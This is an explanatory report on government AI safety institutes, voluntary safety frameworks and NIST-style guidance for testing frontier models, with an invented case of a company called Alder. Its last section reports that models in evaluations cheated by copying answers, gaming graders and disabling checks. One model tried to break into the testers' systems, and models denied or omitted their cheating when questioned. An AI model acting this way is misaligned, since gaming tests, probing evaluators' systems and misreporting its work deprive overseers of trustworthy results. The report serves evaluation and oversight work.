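# Government AI safety institutes: voluntary guidance and the evaluation of frontier models

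## What government AI safety institutes are and what developers have promised

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the money to train them. Institute staff try to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They also publish advice on how to test for such dangers and what to do about them. Most institutes cannot license a model, block its release or fine its developer, and no developer has to take their advice.

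Since 2023, a number of developers have published safety frameworks, which are company policies that name the abilities they regard as dangerous and the steps they will take when a model acquires one. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies jointly promised to write such policies. The companies mostly decide the details of their promises themselves, and government testers have little power to compel them. How far the testers can hold the companies to these promises is still unsettled.

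### From Bletchley to an international network

The institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. At the summit, the government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, which it had started that spring with £100 million, into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

The British body, UK AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is the largest of the institutes. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who can also use publicly funded supercomputers. It tests models before and after release, funds outside research and releases free testing software. It has no statutory right to see a model. Companies grant access voluntarily and could withdraw it without breaking the law. In February 2025 ministers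 renamed the body the AI Security Institute, which kept the same initials, and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias and freedom of speech.

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. In May 2024 Singapore gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the state had founded two years earlier with S$50 million. Both institutes write evaluation guides and take part in joint tests with their counterparts abroad, but neither can order a developer to do anything.

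An international network connects these bodies. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it has since published a list of key practices and open questions for measurement. The network cannot bind its members or the companies. Within ten months in 2025, the British and American institutes and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names, though testing of dangerous capabilities continued under all three.

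### The US centre under three names

The American institute appears in the documents under three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards but does not regulate. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, a fraction of the British budget. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a congressional hearing.

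The third name evidently came from a change in federal vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST last modified its general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. Within two weeks of the order, by 12 October, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

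Trump explained the new name to reporters in December by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The change has caused confusion. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, and some agencies went on writing "AI" after the order. NASA was still working through its web pages in November, when it updated *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), an explainer from before the order. In federal documents from late 2026, an "SI system" is what others call an AI system. When CAISSI asks for comments on a draft about "SI-driven uplift", it means the help that people get from AI models, including ordinary ones.

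Under its new name, the centre has much the same tasks as Lutnick assigned in June 2025, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also helps industry write voluntary standards, assesses foreign models for back doors and covert foreign influence, and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

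CAISI belongs to an international network, but it is also supposed to represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These roles fit together awkwardly because one of its partners in the network, the European Union, regulates American models. Safety as such also has little place in the centre's description of its work. Of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented for the centre that March, three concerned the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China. The other two were secure deployment and the protection of American AI from adversaries. CAISI did run a careful test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but with these priorities it is unlikely to take up every danger that a company's safety framework covers, such as the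 loss of human control over a model.

The centre is also less secure than its list of tasks suggests, because one administration created it and a member of the next one's cabinet could remake it. In spring 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte called for a law to make it a permanent unit of NIST, MeriTalk reported. Its leadership changed quickly in the same months. Officials removed the director, Collin Burns, after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration, according to the *Washington Post* account that MeriTalk cites. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head in July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October there were reports that three senior officials would move to the White House.

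### An office that can compel

The European Union's AI Office is a different kind of body, with legal powers over developers. The European Commission created it in early 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Since August 2025 that law has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with heavier ones for models that pose what it calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission, acting through the office, could enforce these duties. The office may demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

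UK AISI and CAISSI cannot force a developer to let them examine a new model, though they might make a refusal public. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that refuses a formal request from the AI Office to examine a model can be fined for the refusal itself. The EU still relies partly on voluntary means, since developers may sign a code of practice to show that they comply.

### What a safety framework contains

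Companies began writing safety frameworks before any government asked them to. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The frameworks have similar parts. Each covers a few risk domains, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research or escapes human control. For each domain, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would need stronger safeguards or the company would have to stop. The company also commits to evaluating whether a model has reached the threshold, to applying safeguards if it has, and to a rule about who decides what happens next.

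In an invented example, a company named Alder writes into its framework a threshold that is reached when its model enables people with ordinary programming skills to break into a mid-sized firm's network, a job that otherwise takes a specialist. Nobody could test that wording as it stands, so Alder adds a measurable criterion. It will run a trial in which some novices have the model and others have only the web, and will treat the threshold as reached if the success rate is at least 20 percentage points higher with the model. The difference in success rates is called the model's uplift.

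Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Alder first tests the model on 40 practice networks. It will go on to the human trial if the model breaks into 10 or more without help. With a plain prompt, the model breaks into 6. Alder's engineers then give it better tools and more computing time, and it breaks into 14. Without this work, which evaluators call elicitation, Alder would not have run the human trial.

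Alder recruits 60 novices and divides them evenly. With the model, 9 of 30 succeed, and without it, 2 of 30 do. The measured uplift is therefore 23 points, which appears to cross the 20-point threshold. But the groups are small, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 points to about 42, so the true uplift could easily be below 20. Alder would treat the threshold as reached under a cautious framework, which requires this unless the whole interval is below 20, but not under a permissive one, which requires the whole interval to be above 20. If Alder has not chosen between these rules in advance, its managers will have to choose once the model is finished and a launch date is set.

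Suppose Alder treats the threshold as reached. Under its framework, it must now train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter to catch them, check who holds each account, and tighten security around the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief would need to run it. Alder then runs a safeguard evaluation, in which it pays specialists to try to get round the protections against misuse. The framework allows release only if the specialists get useful answers to no more than 5 per cent of a set of forbidden requests. They get useful answers to 30 per cent, so Alder holds the model back while it rebuilds the filter. On a second attempt the figure is 3 per cent, the executive named in the framework signs the approval, and the model goes on sale.

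Alder chose every number in this story, as well as the tasks, the recruits and the specialists, and it could amend the framework a week before the launch. The framework still has some value, because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with a written, numerical threshold. If Alder had promised only to "take appropriate measures against serious cyber risk", they would have almost nothing to compare it with.

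### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the accord of 2026

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments turned this practice of a few companies into a joint promise. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They would explain how they planned to keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed one. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

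The remaining undertakings concern accountability and openness. Signatories are to assign responsibilities and resources inside the company, and to tell the public how they carry out the other undertakings, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should share fuller details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate". They are also to explain how outsiders take part in judging the risks, "if at all", so a company can keep this promise without giving any institute access to its models, provided it says so publicly.

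Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. By the end of 2025 at least twelve of the twenty had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Several of these missed the Paris deadline. The other signatories are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. The US centre assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model in 2026 as part of its work on foreign systems. A government can evidently test a signatory's model without the company's help if the weights are available for anyone to download, as Z.ai's were.

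A second joint promise came on the day of the renaming order, when Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page text, which has four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, and make sure that models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

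All six companies had already signed the Seoul text and published frameworks, so the accord added no new companies. It is firmer than the Seoul text on one point, the outside check. Mascellino's account of the accord mentions neither capability thresholds nor a role for CAISSI in the auditing. The accord creates no legal duty; Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House has since launched a Super Intelligence Force to put the accord into practice, and that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

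A government institute could have affected Alder's case in several ways. Before the trial, it could have published advice on how many novices to recruit and how to report an uncertain result, which raises the question of what a body without legal power can usefully publish. After the launch, a journalist or customer could have compared Alder's report with that advice and asked why the company chose 20 points and whether it followed its own rule. How well guidance works as a check on promises depends on how much the company discloses and how exactly it worded the promise. The institute could also have run its own trial of the same model and measured an uplift of 12 points, or 35. Alder's framework would then need a rule for which result counts, and the example doesn't yet include one.

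## What nonbinding guidance is and what an institute can usefully publish

Nonbinding guidance is published advice that itself carries no legal penalty for those who ignore it. If an institute had advised developers to recruit at least 200 people for a trial like Alder's, Alder could still have recruited 60 without breaking any law. Other people may attach consequences to the advice later, however. One NIST draft on cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs, according to *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

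### One requirement in six forms

Suppose a government, a standards committee and a company all want developers to test for biological misuse before release. The wordings below are invented, but each is typical of its kind.

| Form | How the requirement might read | Who decides the text | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | *A developer shall test each model for biological misuse before release.* | A legislature, or an agency with power from one | A fine, or an order to withdraw the model |
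| Code of practice tied to a law | *Signatories will test for biological misuse before release and send the regulator the results.* | Experts and companies, with a regulator's approval | The developer must show in some other way that it obeys the law |
| Consensus technical standard | *The organization shall test for biological misuse before release and record the results as in Annex B.* | A committee of a standards body | The developer cannot claim to meet the standard |
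| Nonbinding guidance | *Developers should test for biological misuse before release and compare the results with those of people who have only the web.* | An institute, usually after public comment | Nothing, unless somebody objects |
| Evaluation report | *Before release, we tested this model for biological misuse. It raised the success rate by 12 points.* | The institute's testers | There is no instruction to ignore |
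| Company policy | *We will test our models for biological misuse before release.* | The company | The company breaks its word, or amends the policy |

A regulation and a guideline could be worded almost identically, except that the regulation uses "shall" where the guideline uses "should". They differ in who may change the text and in what happens to a developer that disregards it. An evaluation report makes factual claims about one model, so unlike advice, it can be factually wrong.

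People most often confuse guidance with technical standards, because both are voluntary and NIST works on both. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a standard as a document that participants agree on by consensus, that a recognised body approves, and that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Companies do much of the work on the committees that write standards. NIST can issue a guideline without consensus, so its staff can keep a recommendation that every developer dislikes, but no developer has agreed to the result. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) groups standards with certification schemes and statements of principle as "soft law", meaning rules that nobody can enforce, and finds that soft law on AI has developed far more quickly than hard law.

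Voluntary guidance can also become a formal standard and then a legal requirement. In July 2026, NIST released its first "Zero Draft", a set of templates for the documents that developers publish about their models and data. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST plans to revise the draft after a comment period that closed on 16 September, then offer the final version to a standards body, which may develop it into a consensus standard. If a law later refers to that standard, the templates could become compulsory.

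### How NIST writes a guideline

NIST sometimes starts by asking the public what its guidance should cover. It did this for the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies received in March 2026.

Staff then write what NIST calls an initial public draft. On 30 January 2026, CAISI released one, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, and a glossary follows. CAISI announced the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and gave readers 60 days to comment on what was missing or wrong, and on which practices were established and which were only emerging.

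Researchers at Princeton University replied that evaluators should measure a model's reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy was not enough. Industry commenters often ask for less demanding guidance. On AI 800-1, an earlier draft about managing misuse, the software trade association SIIA asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for carrying it out. NIST staff weigh such comments and revise the text, sometimes more than once. They issued the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on the second draft until 15 March.

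This procedure looks like the one American agencies follow for binding rules, but NIST has no duty to answer comments on a guideline. An agency making a binding rule normally has to answer the significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if it fails to. NIST also does not always let outsiders see what others asked for. People could comment on the second draft of AI 800-1 through a public docket. For AI 800-2, they sent emails that NIST said it did not plan to publish, though it warned that the law might require disclosure. NIST has been more open elsewhere. *Public Comments Draft SP 800-172A R3* (2026), a page about a cybersecurity document, lists seven commenters by name and date, including the US Navy. Secrecy is a problem for guidance on frontier models because the companies with the most expertise are also the ones the advice is meant to restrain. If a recommendation gets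 weaker between drafts, readers cannot tell whether a developer asked for the change.

The newest draft is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which CAISSI published on 24 November 2026 as SP 2400-801. Comments are due by 22 February 2027. The 90-day comment period is 30 days longer than the one for AI 800-2.

### Why a government institute should write it, and why perhaps not

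Universities, trade associations and developers could all publish advice on testing for biological misuse. The argument for giving this job to a government institute has four premises, each of which can be disputed.

**Institutes see several developers' methods.** A developer knows its rivals' tests only from what they publish. Government testers who have worked with several companies can compare their methods and notice, for example, that one company gets much better performance from its models because it gives them better tools. NIST bases the practices in AI 800-2 partly on CAISI's work with leading American developers. Fort (2024) similarly argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that UK AISI's evaluations give it scientific knowledge that standards committees can use.

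But companies can withdraw this access, so an institute that wants to see the next model has a reason to recommend only what those companies already do. The danger seems greater for an evaluation report, which names a company, than for a guideline, which usually names none. Outside researchers can reduce it by objecting when a public draft is too soft, and testers can reduce it by studying models with downloadable weights, which requires no one's permission. Even so, advice that staff draw from current practice will tend to be about as demanding as the practice of the best company in the sample, and if all the companies omit a test, the institute may not think of it either.

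Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge of threats. The American centre oversees a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which includes staff from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Weapons specialists may know at which steps most people who try to make a pathogen fail. A test focused on those steps will reveal more about the danger than a general biology quiz.

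A list of those steps would also help an attacker. The usual solution is to publish the method, such as how to choose a comparison group and report uncertainty, and give the sensitive tasks to developers in private. This works well for most measurement advice, but readers have to trust that the secret tasks are the right ones. They may have to take more on trust in future. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, told three agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, as Senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a letter to two White House officials.

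A government AI safety institute sells no models, so it loses no sales if a test goes badly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that under the voluntary commitments, companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results themselves. They also pay for safety measures that a rival can skip. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett points out that pausing is so expensive that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) repeats his warning.

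But governments have interests too, and the American record in 2026 is poor. The national cyber director was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary to justify this instruction and the removal of two directors. That month, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) revealed that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, had deleted a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

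Political pressure may also affect technical writing. In November 2024, NIST approved an early version of Julia Lane's *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2024) for release as a public draft. It discussed how to measure whether standards reduce "bias". The version that NIST published in January 2026, under a new administration, refers instead to "systematic errors", and the reasoning in that passage is otherwise almost unchanged. This could be an ordinary edit, but the new administration's hostility to work on bias seems a likelier reason.

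In the centre's defence, some people told ABC News that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money, which it needs because its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, though its head would presumably still answer to the Commerce Secretary. The best defence is that guidance has continued to come out since the order to stop publishing findings, with the Zero Draft in July and the uplift draft in November. Advice on how to run a trial doesn't embarrass companies or reveal weaknesses in particular models, so officials have less reason to suppress it.

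Institutes can revise their guidance faster than a legislature or a standards body can. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, according to Fort, although a committee may start sooner. An institute can replace a guideline whenever its staff have a better one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that institutes also make standards bodies faster and improve their work by supplying experts and money. Institutes vary in how forcefully they do this, from light-touch work on standards in Japan to enforcement in the European Union.

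An institute may publish guidance too slowly to keep up with developers. The two drafts of AI 800-1 came out six months apart, and Lane's paper was published fourteen months after it was approved as a draft. Developers release several new models in that time, and advice about a particular benchmark can be useless once every leading model gets full marks. Advice on method lasts longer, because a trial will need a comparison group whatever the model can do. An institute could keep such principles in the main text and put task lists and numbers in an annex that it updates every few months.

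There is also a tradeoff between speed and legitimacy. Fort scores three groups of countries that might write standards together on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. The allies that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit score high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, because they leave out most of the world. A globally inclusive group has the opposite scores. Adding China to the United States and its allies gives medium responsiveness and legitimacy with high expertise. By the same reasoning, a single institute that writes alone should be the quickest and have the weakest claim to speak for anyone else. That is tolerable for advice on sample sizes but harder to accept for a threshold of severe risk, because a pandemic would harm people everywhere. Fort nevertheless gives safety thresholds as an example of what the Seoul group should write, since its members have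 similar values and risk tolerance.

Another objection, which applies to guidance from any author, is that a minimum can become the most that anyone does. Suppose Alder had planned a trial with 300 people and then read that 200 were enough. Its managers would probably save the money, and they could describe the smaller trial as following government advice. Guidance may therefore improve the weakest developers while making the most careful ones lazier. An institute can limit the damage by describing both a basic level and a better one, and by saying which practices are established and which are emerging. SIIA's "aspirational" label would serve this purpose, but companies would also learn from it which recommendations they could skip without embarrassment. The effect on the best developers depends partly on their own promises, because guidance that accepts 200 participants doesn't release a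 company from a commitment to 300 in its safety framework.

Together, the premises make a good case for having institutes write advice on method, where they have relevant experience and politicians have little reason to interfere. The case is weaker for advice on how much danger to accept, which is a political judgement.

### Three tests of usefulness

A guideline can help an engineer run a test well, and it can help an outsider find out whether a developer has done what it should. The main readers of AI 800-2 are technical staff, who may find its glossary useful even though a glossary contains no instructions. Since the law imposes no penalty for ignoring the advice, any pressure on an unwilling developer has to come from people who notice and care that it has done so. Three tests follow from this.

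Useful guidance is specific enough that a developer can clearly fail to follow it. "Assess biological misuse carefully before release" is too vague, because every developer will say it was careful. "Compare people who have the model with people who have only the web" is better, because a developer that gave the model a multiple-choice exam instead has clearly not followed it.

**Can an outsider observe compliance?** Suppose the guideline also tells developers to decide before the trial what result would trigger stronger safeguards. This is sound advice, and Alder, in the invented example, got into difficulty because it had not done this. But a company could choose its rule after seeing the data and claim to have chosen it earlier. If the guideline tells developers to publish the rule before the trial, anyone can check the date. Advice on reporting usually does well on this test. With a template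 for public documentation, such as the Zero Draft, readers can see which fields a company has left blank.

**Does it say something that developers could not credibly say themselves?** Alder's trial had only 30 people in each group, so the interval around its 23-point uplift was very wide. With the same success rates, it would have needed about 105 people in each group to narrow the interval to 10 points either side. Readers would suspect Alder of saving money if it said 30 people were enough, and of attacking a competitor if it said a rival's trial was too small. An institute can make both points more credibly. NIST has made the broader criticism that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured, let alone evidence that the measurements are valid.

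A bigger trial would not have settled Alder's case, because an interval from 13 to 33 still includes the threshold of 20. The most useful part of a guideline for Alder would have been the recommendation to publish a decision rule in advance. That recommendation easily passes the first two tests. It does less well on the third because any company could recommend the same thing, though few would volunteer to bind themselves to a rule if their rivals did not.

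The tests can conflict with other aims. A precise number makes it easy to tell when a developer has failed, but it goes out of date quickly. A developer that publishes everything an outsider would need to check its biology evaluations may publish something dangerous. An institute can sometimes avoid this danger by asking for evidence of the process, such as the date of the decision rule or the name of the outside reviewer, and leaving the tasks secret.

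### Measuring whether guidance works

A guideline could pass all three tests and still have no effect. NIST has published one proposal for measuring such effects, the report by Lane, an economist and professor emerita at New York University. The report, NIST GCR 26-069, belongs to a series for contractors' work and carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect NIST's views. It covers the consensus standards of bodies such as ISO, but its reasoning applies to guidance with little change. Lane found very little earlier research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and nobody had yet applied the report's approach to them.

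Lane begins with a theory of change, an explicit account in five stages of how an activity should lead to its goal. For the uplift guideline, the inputs would be the experts' time and existing research, the activities would be drafting and consultation, and the output would be the published document. The outcome would be that developers run better trials, and the goal would be less harm and more justified trust. Counting publications measures only the output. Lane treats adoption as the main outcome, because a standard has no value until people use it. "If you just ask for standards, you're going to get a lot of standards," she said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, but people may not adopt them.

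The evaluator then has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the guideline. Suppose 4 of 10 American developers report a confidence interval for their uplift trials before the guideline appears, and 8 of 10 do so a year later. Some of that increase of 40 percentage points may have happened anyway. If the number among 10 comparable developers abroad rose from 3 to 5 over the same year, the general trend probably accounts for 20 of the 40 points, and the guideline for about 20. Economists call this method difference in differences.

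This comparison can easily mislead. Foreign developers can download the guideline too, and if some followed it, the estimate of 20 is too low. The American developers that helped write it may have been more careful than the others from the start, a problem Lane calls self-selection. With ten companies in each group, one company's decision moves the result by 10 points. Lane accepts that a full evaluation may sometimes have too few cases or too many confounding factors. Frontier AI is probably such a case because it has so few developers.

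The final goals are even harder to measure. In agricultural research, Lane's comparison case, investments most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off. A guideline on biological misuse aims to prevent events that are already rare, so a decade without an attack would be little evidence that it worked. Evaluators will mostly have to rely on signs of adoption. Lane suggests downloads, citations, surveys of possible adopters, and a comparison of what organisations publish with what the standard prescribes. Downloads show only interest, and companies can overstate their adoption in surveys. Comparing published documents with the standard takes more work, but an outsider can do it without the company's help if the company has published enough.

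## Guidance on how to test a model and report the result

Four documents now advise testers on how to measure what a frontier model can do. NIST released two of them early in 2026, a draft on automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) and a report on statistics (AI 800-3). In July the institutes' network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers. CAISSI followed in November with SP 2400-801, a draft on uplift, which covers trials with people. The other three cover tests in which a model works through a set of tasks by itself.

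AI 800-2 is still a draft. NIST stopped taking comments on 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. In July the network, whose guide builds on AI 800-2, was still linking to the January draft. A developer that claims to follow AI 800-2 is therefore citing advice that NIST may still change.

### What the score is supposed to mean

The 40 practice networks in the invented Alder example were an automated benchmark. Alder used them as a proxy for whether its model could help someone break into a real firm. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI tells evaluators in the AI 800-2 draft to write down at the start what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should also record whether each benchmark measures the ability directly or is a proxy.

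Measurement specialists call the ability in question the construct. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct that the tester says it does. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman, says that a high score on a set of maths problems, for example, may not show that a model can reason mathematically.

The network asks testers to define the construct in practical terms, to say what the definition leaves out, and to measure its component skills separately. Alder might define its construct as gaining control of a simulated office network within 24 hours, and state that nobody was defending the network. A reader would then know that the score is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a firm with an alert security team.

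Testers should also read the questions. If every leading model gets nearly full marks, testers can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish between them. If the questions were on the internet when a developer collected its training data, the model may have memorised the answers, so the network suggests keeping some questions or answers private. A human score on the same questions helps readers judge whether a model's score of 10 per cent is poor or alarmingly high.

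CAISI considers automated benchmarks best for tasks that are structured, easy to verify and stable over time, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people. Evaluators can also be tempted to measure whatever a computer can mark. A multiple-choice quiz on virology is much cheaper than a laboratory trial, but a model can do very well on the quiz without being much help to a novice in a laboratory.

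### Controlling how the model takes the test

Once testers have chosen a benchmark, they must write the prompts, choose the tools and set how long the model may reason before it answers. These choices can change the score a great deal, as they did when Alder's model went from 6 networks to 14.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for these decisions as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. External validity means the test resembles real use. Performance optimisation, NIST's name for elicitation, conflicts with comparability because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The network's answer is to grade all models the same way but let the prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out the most each model can do. That is normally the aim when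 a company wants to know whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

Elicitation can also go too far. If Alder's engineers tried out their prompts on the same 40 networks that they used for the final score, some of the improvement from 6 to 14 may come from tricks that work only on those networks. According to the network, this is among the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets, of which testers use:

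- two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves;
- 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks to tune prompts and settings;
- the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which they have not looked at, for the score that they report.

Alder has 40 practice networks, so this leaves about nine for the final score. Its rule was to go on to a human trial if the model broke into 10 or more, so it would have to restate the rule as a share, and a share of nine practice networks is a very rough measure. The network acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks matters more. With a benchmark this small, Alder would do better to build more practice networks. If it can't do that, tuning on the test set is at least the more cautious error, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, while too little elicitation makes it look less dangerous.

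Several less obvious settings can also distort a score:

- **Safeguards.** A model that refuses a question looks the same in the total as a model that doesn't know the answer. Testers should report whether the safeguards were on and whether they tried to get round them.
- **The host.** Companies that run a model for customers sometimes compress it or shorten the text it can take in. Testers can catch a degraded copy by comparing a few early results with scores that the developer has published.
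- **The grader.** Another AI model often marks open-ended answers. Testers should have people mark a sample of the same answers and see whether the marks agree.
- **Signs of a test.** A model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that it is being evaluated. Testers should report any case in which the model remarks on this, although a model that makes no such remark may still have noticed.

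The network also advises testers to start with small runs, label each version of the test, and keep full logs with the model version and every setting. Without these records, nobody can repeat the test later or find out why two testers got different scores. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret the results or which steps a poorly funded tester should do first.

### Models that cheat

A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe what CAISI found when it searched its old logs of agent tests, in which models use software tools to work through long tasks. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator built it.

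CAISI divides the cases into two types. In "solution contamination", the model gets hold of the answer. Some tests were hacking puzzles from past competitions, in which the solver must find a secret string. Some models searched the web for a contestant's write-up and copied the string. In "grader gaming", the model satisfies the automatic marking without doing the task. One model had to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, and the marking program recorded a success. Another model, told to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, disabled the check.

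Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. Models solved the task by cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and in 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, for the two types of cheating, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was 4.8 per cent on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. That benchmark had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them, so the high rate reflects those tasks as much as the models. These figures are all lower bounds, and CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

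UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, looked at attempts to cheat and found that every model the institute checked had made them in some of its cyber tests. The British definition of cheating is wider, covering any action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, whether or not it improves the score, so the two institutes' figures are not comparable. In the most striking case, staff had mistakenly made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

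UK AISI also tested two simple ways of detecting cheating, asking the models about their conduct and checking their written reasoning, and neither worked well. When staff asked, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

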